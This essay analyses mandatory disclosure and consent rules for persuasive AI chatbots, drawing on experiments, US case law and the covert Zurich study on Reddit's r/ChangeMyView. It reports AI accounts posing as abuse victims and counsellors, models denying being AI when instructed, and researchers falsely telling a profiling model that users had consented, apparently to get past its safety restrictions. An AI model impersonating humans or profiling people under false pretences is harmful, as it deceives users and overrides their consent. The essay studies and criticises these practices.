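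Operators have a reason to resist such a rule, because disclosing the intent to persuade also damaged the campaign's reputation. Rauchfleisch and Jungherr point out that governments and other institutions that use chatbots to inform people would face the same damage. A health service that disclosed that its chatbot was trying to persuade people to get vaccinated might lose influence and goodwill, even if everything the chatbot said was accurate.

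## Is mandatory disclosure justified?

Mandatory disclosure is easier to justify as a matter of honesty than as protection against persuasion. A company that lets its chatbot pass for a human wrongs the people it fools, even if none of them changes their mind. A notice that a chatbot is an AI is not enough to protect people's judgement or to hold operators to account.

### A right not to be deceived

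In May 2023, the philosopher Daniel Dennett called in *The Atlantic* for a ban on "counterfeit people", meaning AI systems that pass for human. In the extracts reprinted in Daily Nous' *Dennett on AI*, he calls them "the most dangerous artifacts in human history". Dennett's case rests on predictions about trust and democracy. A simpler argument needs no predictions:

1. It is wrong to deceive people, without a very good reason, about something that matters to how they deal with you.
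2. It matters to people whether they are dealing with a human or a machine.
3. An operator whose chatbot passes for a human deceives people about this.
4. So the operator must make sure people know it is an AI, even if knowing wouldn't change their opinions.

The second premise is plausible because people do things for other people that they wouldn't do for software. In Tomaino and Jung's experiments, people argued back more when they thought their partner was human, apparently because a human might change their mind. Someone who spends an hour trying to persuade a bot has wasted that hour, even if their own opinion hasn't changed. A post on Oxford's Practical Ethics blog compares this kind of false belief to that of a passenger who boards a train to Cambridge thinking it goes to Oxford. The passenger boards voluntarily but isn't doing what they meant to do.

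Disclosure also matters for political reasons. Fisher (2024), in *Something AI Should Tell You*, imagines discovering that bots rather than people were promoting a change to the UK's voting system. She thinks we could then discount the view, because bots don't get a say in such matters. Someone who sees 500 accounts calling for proportional representation would want to know how many belong to real voters.

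The third premise is true only when people are misled, and hardly anyone mistook Rauchfleisch and Jungherr's campaign chatbot for a human. The argument therefore supports rules that forbid AI agents to pose as people, and that require them to disclose that they are AI wherever people are likely to be mistaken and to answer truthfully when asked. It gives little support to requiring a permanent banner on a chatbot that everyone recognises as one, although such a banner would be a small burden.

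A general right to know about AI would be much harder to defend. *Are clinicians ethically obligated to disclose their use of medical machine learning* (2025) rejects the argument that doctors must disclose their use of AI because patients have a right to refuse it. The paper's reason is that this argument relies on a right to act on one's rational concerns, which is implausibly broad. A patient could have rational concerns about how well the doctor slept, for example. The right not to be deceived is narrower. It rules out a chatbot signing its messages "Sarah from your local branch", because the signature presents the chatbot as a person, but it doesn't rule out a doctor using software to help read a scan.

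The same argument applies to an operator's purpose. Rauchfleisch and Jungherr, drawing on earlier philosophical work, hold that covert influence is objectionable because it conceals its purpose. A shopper who takes a sales agent for a neutral adviser is mistaken about something that probably matters more to them than whether the adviser is human. If the right covers mistakes about whether an adviser is human, it is hard to see why it wouldn't cover mistakes about the adviser's purpose. The right therefore supports intent disclosure wherever a persuasive AI agent looks neutral.

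### Protecting people's judgement

Legislators more often defend disclosure as a form of protection:

1. Persuasive AI agents lead people to opinions and choices they would reject if they weighed the case properly.
2. Disclosure helps people weigh the case properly.
3. This help is worth more than disclosure costs.
4. So the law should require disclosure.

The second premise looks weak for identity disclosure, because most experiments on opinions found that disclosure barely changed an AI's influence. Fisher suggests another way it could help. Human liars usually have motives we can guess, whereas a language model may invent a citation for no reason. A reader who knows a model wrote the text can look up the citations. Fisher admits that few people know what to check, but expects them to learn. She also thinks this argument is weaker for text than for realistic fake videos, since developers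 have good reasons to make chatbots accurate.

In *Automated Propaganda* (2025), the philosophers Chomanski and Lauwaert argue that the law shouldn't require labels on AI-generated political content, partly because people reason very poorly about politically relevant information, including whether an account is a bot. For example, a partisan could easily decide that the other side's supporters are mostly bots. Lin and Zhang found that an AI label made people worse at telling true posts from false ones, which fits this argument, though people might improve with practice.

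Intent disclosure reduces an AI's influence, but nobody has shown that it leaves people with better opinions. It can still be defended as a way to help people judge the AI's arguments. Someone who reads a lawyer's brief knows to look for the other side's arguments. An intent disclosure similarly tells users that the AI is arguing one side rather than weighing both, so they can decide how much checking to do. Users don't seem to disengage in response. People who saw Rauchfleisch and Jungherr's intent disclosure wrote slightly more messages to the chatbot than people who saw no notice (3.4 compared with 3.0).

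### Holding operators to account

1. Whoever tries to influence the public should be answerable for how they do it.
2. People can't hold an operator to account without knowing who it is and what it is doing.
3. Disclosure tells them.
4. So the law should require disclosure.

An identity notice such as "you are chatting with an AI" does not satisfy the third premise, because it does not tell people who is responsible. They need sponsor disclosure to learn that, and intent disclosure to learn what the operator is trying to do. In the campaign experiment, people judged the campaign more harshly only after reading the intent disclosure.

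This argument doesn't depend on users reading the notice. Each user sees only their own conversation and can't tell whether the chatbot says something different to everyone else. If operators had to file their chatbots' aims and instructions where an auditor could check them, one journalist or rival campaign could expose a problem affecting thousands of conversations.

Public blame may be unfair, though. Jungherr and Rauchfleisch found that people think worse of an organisation for using AI at all, so an honest civic group could lose support by disclosing this, while a dishonest operator could file a bland statement and lose nothing.

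### Trust in human conversation

Dennett compared counterfeit people with counterfeit money, which harms even people who never touch a fake note, because it makes everyone wary of real ones. Philosophical Disquisitions' *Do Counterfeit Digital People Threaten the Cognitive Elite?*, a blog post by the philosopher John Danaher, sets out Dennett's argument roughly like this:

1. If something risks destroying democracy or freedom, the law should ban it and severely punish those who create it.
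2. Counterfeit people risk destroying both.
3. So the law should ban counterfeit people and severely punish those who create them.

Dennett supports the second premise by arguing that people instinctively trust anything that behaves like a human, and that powerful companies can exploit this trust to manipulate them. Once people realise that trusting by default isn't safe, they have to check everyone they talk to, and they may eventually give up and become passive.

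Danaher doesn't think the argument is particularly good, and lists several objections that critics could raise. People may find technical ways to tell humans from machines, and AI can make people more capable, for example as a personal tutor. Democracy may need the consent of the governed without requiring that they be well informed. Danaher accepts that powerful people could still use counterfeit people to manipulate others and threaten their freedom, but he thinks many other kinds of AI pose the same threat. The shopping chatbot, for example, steered people without posing as a human. The first premise is also too strong, because many things carry some risk to democracy, including newspapers and political parties, and the law's response should depend on how large the risk is.

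A disclosure rule needs a much weaker argument than a ban does. It is enough to show that hidden AI makes people somewhat more suspicious of one another and that a simple notice reduces the suspicion. In *Disclosure by Design*, a paper from the UK's AI Security Institute, Gausen, Wallbridge and colleagues (2026) suggest that if any call or message might come from a hidden AI, people could become suspicious by default, which is tiring. Fisher argues that we can tell each other things only because listeners expect speakers to be sincere, and she worries that "fleets of undercover bullshitters" could wear that expectation away, though she calls this risk speculative.

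The harm falls on third parties, whose honest messages now look suspect. That is a good reason for a law, even though the size of the harm is unknown, because users who don't mind being fooled can't consent on other people's behalf.

*We URGENTLY need a federal law forbidding AI from impersonating humans* (Marcus, 2026) revives Dennett's proposal and adds that chatbots should never use the first person. Concern for trust supports a ban on impersonation, but it gives less support to a ban on first-person language, because an openly labelled chatbot that calls itself "I" fools hardly anyone.

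### What if the worst operators don't comply?

Scammers who already break fraud laws won't obey a disclosure rule. How much this matters depends on how many operators ignore the rule and which ones.

#### Illustration: half the operators comply

Rauchfleisch and Jungherr's intent disclosure reduced attitude shift by about 6.8 points. If it worked equally well on every persuasive chatbot, all the chatbots had equally large audiences, and half of the operators complied, the average reduction would be 0.5 × 6.8 = 3.4 points.

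Now suppose that half of the chatbots are harmless and half are misleading. These proportions are invented, like the compliance rates in the table.

| Who complies | Reduction for harmless chatbots | Reduction for misleading chatbots | Overall average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Half of each group | 3.4 points | 3.4 points | 3.4 points |
| 80% of harmless, 20% of misleading | 5.4 points | 1.4 points | 3.4 points |
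| All harmless, no misleading | 6.8 points | 0 points | 3.4 points |

The overall average stays the same, but the reduction in misleading persuasion shrinks and can disappear. In the last row, the rule weakens only the chatbots that were doing no harm.

People might also take a missing notice as a sign that a chatbot has no agenda. If this made each undisclosed misleading chatbot 1 point more persuasive, the 1.4-point reduction in the second row would shrink to about 0.6 points (0.2 × 6.8 − 0.8 × 1). Fisher similarly worries that people may come to trust AI labels more than they should.

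#### Which operators are likely to comply?

Shops, banks and political parties have reputations and assets to lose, so they are more likely to comply with a disclosure rule than scammers or foreign influence operations are. The rule should therefore reduce hidden sponsorship more than it reduces romance scams. It is also much easier for regulators to prove that a notice was missing than that a chatbot's arguments misled people.

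A business that builds on another company's model can leave out an on-screen label. Gausen and colleagues therefore propose that the model itself should disclose that it is an AI whenever a user directly asks, so that disclosure isn't left entirely to the business. Their rules would still let the model play a role, so it could answer yes to "Are you my girlfriend?" but not to "Are you a human?"

Existing models don't reliably disclose that they are AI when asked. In the researchers' 7,000 text tests and 42,000 voice tests, models often disclosed this under ordinary instructions, but much less often when told to play a human character. An instruction never to admit being AI could almost eliminate disclosure. Developers could train models to resist such instructions, which would stop a careless business or a lazy scammer. A more skilled criminal could still take a model whose weights are public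 and retrain it to deny being AI. The proposal also helps only people who are suspicious enough to ask.

### What about useful persuasion?

Simon points out that public bodies could use persuasive AI to draw people away from harmful conspiracy theories or help them quit smoking. A rule that halves the influence of a misleading campaign might do the same to a good one. Even requiring an agent to disclose that it is an AI can make a good campaign less effective. In Ballot and colleagues' experiment, Claude reduced belief in COVID-19 conspiracy theories much more when it posed as a human.

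One reply is that a health service can disclose its aim and still persuade many people. Most users also share that aim, and someone who wants to quit smoking may be glad to hear that the chatbot will push them. Nobody has tested this, but the experiments on intent disclosure mostly involved political opinions, where people have less reason to welcome pressure.

Some loss will probably remain, and the right not to be deceived implies that public bodies should usually accept it. An exemption for beneficial persuasion would require an official to decide which causes are good enough to justify hiding it, and a government would be tempted to include its own. Hidden persuasion could also backfire when people found out, especially among those who already distrust health authorities. The protection argument leaves more room for an exemption, because someone who cares only about outcomes should want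 one if an accurate chatbot would save fewer lives with a notice.

### Don't human persuaders hide their aims?

The law already makes some human persuaders disclose their interests. *Regulating Bot Speech* (Lamo and Calo, 2019) notes that the US Federal Trade Commission requires influencers to reveal when a company is paying them to endorse a product. This weakens the objection that it is unfair to demand disclosure from a chatbot when a friend can urge you to see a film without first announcing that aim. Other persuaders, such as car salespeople, have aims that are obvious from the setting, but someone typing a question into a general assistant may have no idea that it is selling anything.

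In a separate debate about social media content, Fisher, Howard and Kira (2024) argued that platforms should apply the same moderation rules to harmful content whether or not AI produced it. Brown (2026), in *Free Speech and Artificial Intelligence*, broadly agrees but adds that AI now lets ordinary users make convincing fake videos. Similarly, AI lets a persuader with a hidden agenda reach far more people, since a chatbot can talk to millions a day and a canvasser only to a few dozen.

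The comparison with humans is a reason not to require too much disclosure. Canvassers don't have to show voters their training manual, so there seems to be little reason to make a campaign show every user its chatbot's full instructions. If the campaign only had to state briefly who is behind the chatbot and what it is arguing for, it would be disclosing little more than influencers are expected to. If treating chatbots and humans differently still seems unfair, legislators could extend the rule to paid human persuaders who pose as neutral.

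### Is the problem too small, or the notice too easy to ignore?

Chomanski and Lauwaert also argue that the threat of coordinated disinformation, the main motive for labelling laws, looks overstated. The tiny effect of eight weeks of stealth persuasion supports them on mass politics. This weakens the protection argument, especially for rules that are expensive to follow. It doesn't affect the right not to be deceived, because people can be deceived without being persuaded. It also provides little evidence about shopping, where hidden sponsorship had a large effect in a single conversation.

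A more serious objection is that people will soon stop noticing disclosures. Gausen and colleagues cite research showing that on-screen notices lose their effect as people get used to them. A notice that nobody reads doesn't protect anyone's judgement, and it does little for honesty if the operator knows that nobody reads it. This is a good reason to require intent disclosure only from chatbots that have something to promote. Answers given on request don't lose their effect in the same way, because the user has to ask for them.

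### The free-speech question in the United States

The First Amendment to the US Constitution limits the government's power to compel speech as well as its power to restrict it. Brown considers whether the AI, the user or the developer might have speech rights when someone uses a chatbot. The AI's claim is weak because, if it has no interests, the right has nothing to protect. Users have a better claim, based on a right to receive information. But a disclosure notice takes no information away from them, so this right is a stronger objection to banning a chatbot's arguments than to labelling them.

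Courts have not settled whether a chatbot's output is speech. In *Garcia v. Character Technologies*, a lawsuit over a teenager's suicide, Judge Anne Conway wrote in May 2025 that she was "not prepared" to hold "at this stage" that it is, according to an article published by Middle Tennessee State University. Akin Gump's *District Court Denies First Amendment Free Speech Rights for AI Chatbot* adds that the company could still rely on its users' right to receive the chatbot's output. The parties settled in January 2026, so the case will not produce a final answer. Disclosure rules may not depend on that answer, because they require companies or campaigns to say something, and companies and campaigns have speech rights of their own.

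#### Commercial chatbots

The main precedent for commercial disclosures is *Zauderer v. Office of Disciplinary Counsel* (1985). A lawyer had advertised that clients who lost their case would owe no legal fees, without mentioning that they might still owe other costs. The US Supreme Court held that Ohio could require him to say so. Under *Zauderer*, a state can require businesses to give factual, uncontroversial information about their own services, as long as the rule is reasonably related to preventing deception and isn't unduly burdensome. A notice that a sales agent is an AI fits this description well, as does a notice that a seller has paid for a recommendation.

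*NIFLA v. Becerra* (2018) shows the limits of the precedent. California had required licensed pregnancy centres, many of which opposed abortion, to tell clients about free or cheap services from the state, including abortion. The Supreme Court ruled against California because the notice wasn't about the centres' own services and abortion is a controversial subject. It also ruled against a requirement that unlicensed centres announce that they had no licence, because California hadn't shown that anyone was being misled and the long notice could have drowned out the centres' own message.

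The second part of that ruling could make it hard to defend a law that requires an identity notice on every chatbot. The state would need evidence that people mistake chatbots for humans, and the campaign experiment suggests that this is rare when nobody disguises them. There is much better evidence that people make this mistake with AI accounts that pose as people.

The wording of an intent disclosure would also matter. Lamo and Calo describe an appeals court ruling against graphic warnings on cigarette packets, which the court saw as telling people not to smoke rather than informing them. Another appeals court viewed such warnings more favourably. "This assistant promotes products from companies that pay us" gives users information, while "This assistant may try to manipulate you" sounds more like advice to stay away, and a company could argue that it isn't true.

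#### Political chatbots

Political speech has stronger protection. In 1995, the Supreme Court struck down an Ohio law that required campaign leaflets to carry their issuer's name and address. But in *Citizens United* (2010), it upheld disclosure rules for campaign advertisements because voters have an interest in making informed choices. That ruling is a reasonable precedent for requiring a campaign's chatbot to name its sponsor near an election. Requiring the campaign to publish the chatbot's instructions would be riskier, since a court might see them as private strategy.

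Lamo and Calo oppose laws that would make all bots identify themselves. They argue that such laws are too broad because they cover art projects such as @MagicRealismBot, a Twitter account whose appeal depends partly on readers not knowing whether a person writes it. They add that the laws wouldn't stop labelled bots from inflating a politician's follower count or flooding a hashtag. They also warn that once bots carry labels, a foreign government could easily block all of them.

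Lamo and Calo's best objection to mandatory disclosure is that enforcing it could unmask anonymous speakers. If a politician accuses an anonymous critic of being a bot, the critic may have to reveal their identity to prove otherwise. In 2019, Lamo and Calo thought that most people could still prove they were human by holding a conversation, but warned that this would get harder as bots improved. Language models can now hold such a conversation, so the objection is stronger than it was then.

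The objection that disclosure exposes anonymous speakers doesn't apply to a chatbot on a company's or party's own website, because the speaker is already known. Lamo and Calo themselves accept narrow rules for particular kinds of bot, justified by particular harms. The Knight First Amendment Institute's *Cavalier Bot Regulation and the First Amendment's Threat Model* suggests that California's narrow bot law could be a good template. *I Smell a Bot*, a law review comment on the same statute, recommends expanding its commercial part and avoiding any appearance of targeting political content. A law that followed this recommendation would be safer in court, but it could leave out campaign chatbots, where the evidence that intent disclosure works is strongest.

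*Wave of state-level AI bills raise First Amendment problems*, by the free-speech organisation FIRE, makes a similar complaint about bills that require hidden marks in nearly all AI-generated media without addressing any specific problem. Legislators seem to regard disclosure as safer than prohibition. According to R Street Institute's *Update on 2025 State Legislation to Regulate Election Deepfakes* (2025), 17 of the first 20 states with election deepfake laws chose labels over bans, and a federal judge blocked California's ban in 2024.

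#### Could governments abuse disclosure rules?

Chomanski and Lauwaert also argue, as Brown reports, that the better a label is at making people doubt a message, the more tempting it is for a government to investigate its critics for missing labels and leave its friends alone. Intent disclosure reduces an AI's influence more than an identity label does, so by this reasoning it is also more open to abuse. FIRE similarly expected political opponents to exploit proposed AI notices on political broadcasts by filing complaints against one another.

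The danger is greatest if officials have to judge whether a message sounds manipulative. It would be smaller under a rule that covered every campaign chatbot, whatever it argues, and left enforcement to a body the government of the day doesn't control. Selective investigations would still be possible, as they are under campaign finance law.

### Which arguments support which disclosure?

The right not to be deceived and the trust argument both support identity disclosure wherever someone could mistake an AI for a person, such as on the phone, in private messages and on social media. For a chatbot that everyone recognises as an AI, they justify little more than a brief notice and an honest answer when someone asks whether it is one.

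To protect people or provide accountability, a disclosure rule must require agents to reveal their intent to persuade, and accountability also requires naming the sponsor. The protection argument is less certain than the accountability argument, because it depends on whether people who know a chatbot's aim judge its claims better or just resist them all. The case for disclosing intent is strongest when an agent with something to sell presents itself as a neutral adviser, because the right not to be deceived applies there whether or not disclosure improves people's judgment.

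## Should AI persuasion require consent?

A consent rule, which lets people refuse persuasion before it starts, is worth having when an AI agent contacts people who never asked to hear from it, or uses sensitive data to profile the people it talks to. When people open a chatbot themselves, a consent box would probably add little if the chatbot already states its aim clearly. The best-known dispute over consent to AI persuasion involves people who had publicly asked strangers to change their minds.

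### The Reddit experiment

On r/ChangeMyView, a Reddit forum with almost four million users, people post an opinion and invite others to argue against it. A poster who finds a reply convincing awards it a "delta". Between November 2024 and March 2025, researchers linked to the University of Zurich secretly posted AI-written replies there. They described their method in *Can AI Change Your View?*, an unsigned draft.

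A language model screened out posts that required knowledge of events after 2023. The researchers randomly assigned each remaining post to one of three conditions. In the generic condition, the AI saw only the post. In the personalised condition, it also received the poster's gender, age, ethnicity, location and political orientation, which another model had guessed from their last 100 posts and comments. In the third condition, a model trained on replies that had earned deltas imitated the community's style.

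Each time, the system wrote 16 candidate replies and ran a knockout tournament between them, judged by a language model. It posted the winner after a random delay, usually about 15 minutes. The researchers say they read every reply before posting it to make sure it wasn't harmful. They replied to 1,061 posts, dropped those that later disappeared from the forum, and analysed the remaining 478.

| Who replied | Replies that earned a delta | 95% interval |
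|---|---|---|
| AI, personalised | 18% | 13% to 25% |
| AI, generic | 17% | 12% to 23% |
| AI, community style | 9% | 5% to 14% |
| Human users | 3% | 2% to 3% |

The success rate was only about one percentage point higher when the posters were profiled, a difference that could easily be chance. With roughly 160 posts in each condition, the true gain could still be several points, but profiling, the most intrusive part of the experiment, may have had no effect.

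#### Invented lives

Many of the replies contained false claims about who wrote them. The forum's moderators list accounts that posed as a rape victim, a trauma counsellor and a Black man opposed to Black Lives Matter (CMV Mod Team, *META*, 2025). The Decoder's *Researchers used AI to manipulate Reddit users, scrapped study after backlash* adds one that claimed to have been a surrogate mother to argue against banning paid surrogacy. *How Far Did They Go?* (Jaidka and Ahmed, 2026) used a language model to classify 1,532 of the comments after their public release and found that 42.9% claimed a personal identity or experience, which an AI could not have had.

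According to the researchers, no user ever raised the concern that an AI had written the comments. But the forum's rules discouraged such accusations, so some users may have suspected it without saying so. When the moderators revealed the experiment, they had to explain that Rule 3 didn't stop people from discussing the fake accounts. Reddit itself noticed more, and removed 21 of the 34 accounts, according to *We can't tell if we're being persuaded by a person* (Alpert and Adams, 2025), though the order of events is unclear.

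#### Was the AI really six times as persuasive?

The random assignment covered only the AI conditions, so the comparison with humans isn't a proper experiment. Human users chose which posts to answer, and anyone who wrote a hasty two-sentence reply counts towards the 3%. The AI replied early, avoided recent news and posted the best of 16 attempts. The researchers say their results held after they allowed for timing. They also made a fairer comparison, with users who had already earned at least 30 deltas, and the personalised replies did better than 98% of them.

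Excluding the deleted posts may have inflated the AI's measured success rate. Across the three conditions, about 15% of the analysed replies earned a delta. If none of the replies to the 583 deleted posts had earned one, the rate across all 1,061 posts would have been about 7%. The Decoder counts 137 deltas for 1,783 comments, or 7.7%. Both of these lower rates are still more than twice the human rate, although the human rate might need a similar correction.

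Alpert and Adams point out that some of the posters may themselves have been bots or trolls. A delta is also a friendly gesture in a forum where people go to award them, and it doesn't show that anyone still held the new opinion a week later. The AI accounts also lied about personal experiences, so nobody can tell how much of their success came from their arguments. The experiment is decent evidence that covert AI accounts can do well in a forum built for persuasion, but poor evidence about how AI compares with people.

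### How people reacted

The researchers told the moderators about the experiment in March 2025, after it had ended. The moderators said they would have refused permission. They filed an ethics complaint with the university and informed the forum's users on 26 April. They objected to the deception and the profiling. They also said the researchers had switched from the values-based arguments in their approved plan to personalised ones without consulting the ethics committee again.

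Reddit's chief legal officer, Ben Lee, called the experiment "deeply wrong on both a moral and legal level" and announced formal legal demands, according to 404 Media's *Reddit Issuing 'Formal Legal Demands' Against Researchers Who Conducted Secret AI Experiment*. Reddit banned all the accounts.

Retraction Watch's *Experiment using AI-generated posts on Reddit draws fire for ethics concerns* quotes Casey Fiesler, an information scientist, who called the experiment "one of the worst violations of research ethics I've ever seen". Sarah Gilbert of Cornell University was more worried about the forum, which can't serve its purpose if members suspect they are arguing with bots. In Swissinfo's *How a fake news study tested ethical research boundaries*, Dominique Sprumont, who chairs a Swiss research ethics commission, likewise objects that the researchers deliberately broke the rules a community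 had built its trust on.

The university's position shifted. Before the experiment, its ethics committee called the plan "exceptionally challenging" and gave the researchers non-binding advice to inform participants as much as possible and obey the platform's rules. After the complaint, the university formally warned the principal investigator, but described the risks as minimal and the findings as too important to suppress. It later told Swissinfo that the researchers were responsible because the lead researcher had started the experiment after leaving the university in September 2024.

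The researchers initially argued that disclosure would have made the study impossible and that the subject was important enough to justify breaking the rules. They later apologised and decided not to publish. Research Live's *Researchers used Reddit to conduct undisclosed AI-based study* adds that they permanently stopped using the data. The ethics committee promised to review studies more strictly and to coordinate with online communities before future experiments.

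The researchers falsely told the profiling model that users had "provided informed consent and agreed to donate their data". Alpert and Adams think they did this to get around the models' safety restrictions. If so, the researchers expected a model to refuse to profile people without their consent.

### Consent to what?

The people who posted on r/ChangeMyView had given clearer consent to persuasion than almost anyone else online. The researchers made this point in their defence, describing the forum as a place "where people ask for arguments against views they hold". But agreeing to be persuaded doesn't imply agreeing to everything else the researchers did.

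| Consent to | Example of someone who hasn't given it |
|---|---|
| Talk to an AI | A Reddit user who replies to a bot posing as a counsellor |
| Be persuaded | A shopper who asks a chatbot for a book and gets a sales pitch |
| The use of personal data to persuade them | A Reddit user whose old posts an AI mines for their ethnicity and politics |
| Repeated contact | A voter who answers one campaign message and then gets one every day |

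Unlike the Reddit users, the shoppers in Salvi and colleagues' experiment knew they were talking to an AI and had chosen to, but most did not know it was working for someone else.

An agent that is good at changing people's minds can also change their minds about whether to keep talking to it. Someone who agrees to a tenth conversation may be agreeing because of the previous nine. Consent to repeated contact would therefore be safer if it expired after a fixed time and if the agent, which benefits from renewal, were not the one asking for it.

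#### Can a community refuse?

Consent from every poster in the Reddit experiment would not have covered the other people reading the replies. The moderators wrote that "Community-level experiments impact communities, not just individuals", and wanted the university to require moderators' explicit permission before researchers interact with a forum's users. Jaidka and Ahmed also suggest consulting communities, and would explicitly prohibit researchers from impersonating people in places meant for deliberation.

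Moderators can't consent for millions of people the way each person could, but they can refuse for them, as a forum does when it bans undisclosed AI. Refusal by moderators is probably the most practical form of consent in public discussions, because an AI account can't ask every reader for permission. It doesn't help in private messages, where nobody can refuse on the person's behalf.

### Why do researchers need consent when advertisers don't?

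Researchers normally need informed consent because they expose people to risks for the benefit of others. *Ethical Frameworks for Conducting Social Challenge Studies* (Sen, Hébert-Dufresne and colleagues, 2025) lists four conditions for an ethics board to waive consent under US regulations. The research must involve no more than minimal risk, must not damage participants' rights or welfare, and must be impracticable without the waiver. The researchers must also give participants more information afterwards when appropriate.

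These rules didn't bind the Swiss team that ran the Reddit experiment, but they are a useful test, and the experiment does badly on it. An AI that poses as a trauma counsellor can easily advise someone who has been abused, which is hard to describe as minimal risk.

Other researchers have studied AI persuasion with their participants' consent. In *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, people knew they were in a study and might encounter persuasive information. In *Large language models can effectively convince people to believe conspiracies* (2026), an AI argued for false beliefs. Participants knew they were talking to an AI and that what they read might be inaccurate, and everyone who heard the case for a conspiracy theory had to receive a correction before leaving. OpenAI tested its models on a downloaded copy of r/ChangeMyView and recruited people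 to rate the replies.

None of these methods shows how strangers respond when they don't know an experiment is taking place, so the Zurich team was right that requiring consent limits what researchers can learn. But the moderators had a long record of helping researchers who asked first, so the team had options between full disclosure and total secrecy. For example, a commenter on the Retraction Watch article, borrowing an idea from the philosopher Sissela Bok, suggests that researchers could ask a community whether it would accept a certain type of deception, without saying when it would happen.

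Advertisers don't have to ask for consent because people can usually recognise an advertisement, discount it and look away. People also expect researchers, but not advertisers, to have weighed their interests. The first reason no longer applies when the advertiser is a chatbot that looks like a neutral adviser, which makes hidden commercial persuasion much closer to the Reddit experiment than to a billboard.

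#### When companies experiment on their users

A company that gives half its users a more persuasive chatbot and compares sales is running the same kind of experiment as the Zurich team. In 2014, Facebook faced similar criticism for altering the feeds of more than 689,000 users to see how this affected their moods. Defenders argued that Facebook's data policy allowed the experiment. In the United States, federal consent rules mainly cover research that the government funds or regulates, so a company can usually run such a test without consulting an ethics board.

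In *A Case For Ethical and Transparent Research Experiments in the Public Interest* (2025), the Coalition for Independent Technology Research condemns the Reddit experiment but thinks companies are probably running many more like it, with less oversight than scientists have. This is a guess, though companies certainly have the users and the motive to run them.

It makes little difference to users whether the result of an experiment ends up in a journal or a sales meeting. But if a law required consent only for experiments, a company could avoid it by skipping the test and giving the persuasive chatbot to everybody, which would expose twice as many people and leave nobody knowing how it had affected them. It makes more sense to base the consent requirement on what the chatbot does, whether or not anyone is measuring it. The Coalition asks companies and researchers to be open about the experiments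 they run on the public, which would be easier to enforce.

### Consent rules that already exist

#### Personal data in the EU

The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) requires that consent be freely given, specific, informed and unambiguous, so a pre-ticked box doesn't count. People must also be able to withdraw consent as easily as they gave it.

However, companies often don't need consent to use ordinary personal data. They can rely on other grounds, such as their "legitimate interests", and wait for people to object. If someone objects to direct marketing, the company has to stop. Marketers usually do need explicit consent to use sensitive data, such as ethnicity, health and political opinions. Two of the five traits that the Reddit researchers inferred are in this category.

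A chatbot can be persuasive without using personal data, and the GDPR doesn't regulate that kind of persuasion. The generic replies on Reddit were almost as persuasive as the personalised ones, and tailoring also made little difference in Hackenburg and colleagues' much larger experiments. Asking people for consent to use their data protects their privacy, but it would probably reduce a chatbot's influence only slightly. The consent rule in the EU's political advertising law has the same limitation.

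#### Automated calls in the United States

American law on phone calls regulates the contact itself. The Telephone Consumer Protection Act of 1991 requires prior consent for most calls that use an artificial or prerecorded voice. In January 2024, robocalls that used AI to imitate President Biden's voice urged people in New Hampshire not to vote in the state's primary. The next month, the Federal Communications Commission, which enforces the Act, ruled that AI-generated voices count as artificial. Callers who use them therefore need prior consent, generally in writing if they are selling something.

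This rule requires consent for some persuasive AI agents, but it has gaps. It applies when the AI makes the call, and not when a customer phones a company and an AI answers. It also does not cover chatbots that canvass by text, because they do not use a voice. The Act's separate limits on automatic dialling have covered few modern texting systems since a 2021 Supreme Court ruling.

The FCC's decision also carries less weight than it did in 2024. In June 2025, the Supreme Court held in *McLaughlin Chiropractic Associates v. McKesson* that trial courts don't have to follow the agency's interpretation of the Act. A judge could now decide that an AI-generated voice isn't "artificial", though that would be an odd reading of the word.

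### The case for opting in

An opt-in rule respects people's authority to decide who may try to persuade them. Under an opt-out rule, every organisation can try once before a person refuses. If 200 organisations each have an AI phone the same person, that person has to refuse 200 times, even if every AI respects the refusal. Human callers cost enough to limit this, but AI callers don't, so the case for asking first is stronger for AI than for people.

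The success of r/ChangeMyView also shows that persuasion can still work when people opt in. Many people want others to challenge their views, as long as they choose the subject and know the terms.

However, most people won't volunteer. 虎嗅网's *AI的说服靠的不是懂你，是把你淹没* (2026), a Chinese summary of a feature in the journal *Science*, reports that only 73 of 8,000 people (about 0.9%) were willing to talk about politics with an AI. This figure is second-hand, but the response to a campaign's chatbot during the midterms was similarly low, with 1.7% of targeted voters replying.

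Low uptake is fine if the aim is to stop nuisance calls. In political campaigns it is a problem, because the people who opt in to hear from a party will mostly be its supporters, so voters would hear less from the other side. Human canvassers, meanwhile, could still knock on doors without asking first. This is a reason to limit the consent rule to intrusive contact, such as phone calls and private messages, and to let campaigns put clearly labelled chatbots on their websites.

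### The case against

#### People agree without reading

About a fifth of the people who had to view Rauchfleisch and Jungherr's intent disclosure didn't remember it. A consent box in an app would get less attention, and the company that designs it profits when people click "agree".

The eight-week stealth experiment suggests that broad consent may not make people much more likely to notice persuasion. All participants knew they might encounter it, yet those whose assistant argued against their views rated the assistant only 0.13 points higher on a five-point scale for "trying to persuade" them than those with an ordinary assistant did. This isn't a clean test, because 40% of the people assigned the arguing assistant never encountered an argument.

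A meaningless click on a consent prompt can also be worse than no click, because the company can later use it as a defence. If someone complains about a sales agent, the company can reply that they accepted "personalised recommendations" months earlier.

#### Agreement without knowing the aim

A valid request for consent must disclose the AI's intent to persuade, since people can't agree to an aim they don't know about. Beyond this disclosure, consent adds only the power to say no, and people who opened a chatbot themselves can already do that by closing it.

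Being able to refuse persuasion matters more when people can't easily stop using a service. A patient may need a health insurer's app to book an appointment, and a worker may have to use an employer's assistant. They need a way to refuse the persuasion and keep the service. The GDPR's requirement that consent be freely given supports this. A switch that turns off promotion at any time might serve them better than a consent box at the start, because they could decide after seeing what the agent does.

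An experiment could give one group a consent box, another a switch and a third a plain statement of the agent's aim, then measure what people knew, how many refused and whether they were happy with their decision a week later.

#### Children

Children can't give valid consent to something that adults struggle to understand. When an online service relies on consent to use a child's data, the GDPR requires a parent's permission if the child is under 16, though countries can lower that age to 13. But a parent can't judge an agent whose arguments change with every reply, and agents often don't detect that a user is a child. The profiling instructions in the Reddit experiment listed age groups starting at 18, although Reddit accepts users from 13, so the model could only label a 15-year-old as an adult or as "unknown". For children, rules on what agents may do to them would work better than a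 consent rule.

#### Useful advice

Persuasion includes changing what people do, so a consent rule would cover a health chatbot that urges someone with chest pain to call an ambulance. Few people would want a consent box to appear first. Exempting advice that the user has asked for would deal with most such cases, but it would also exempt a chatbot recommending a book to a shopper who asked for one. The exemption would have to exclude cases where the operator has an interest that the user doesn't know about.

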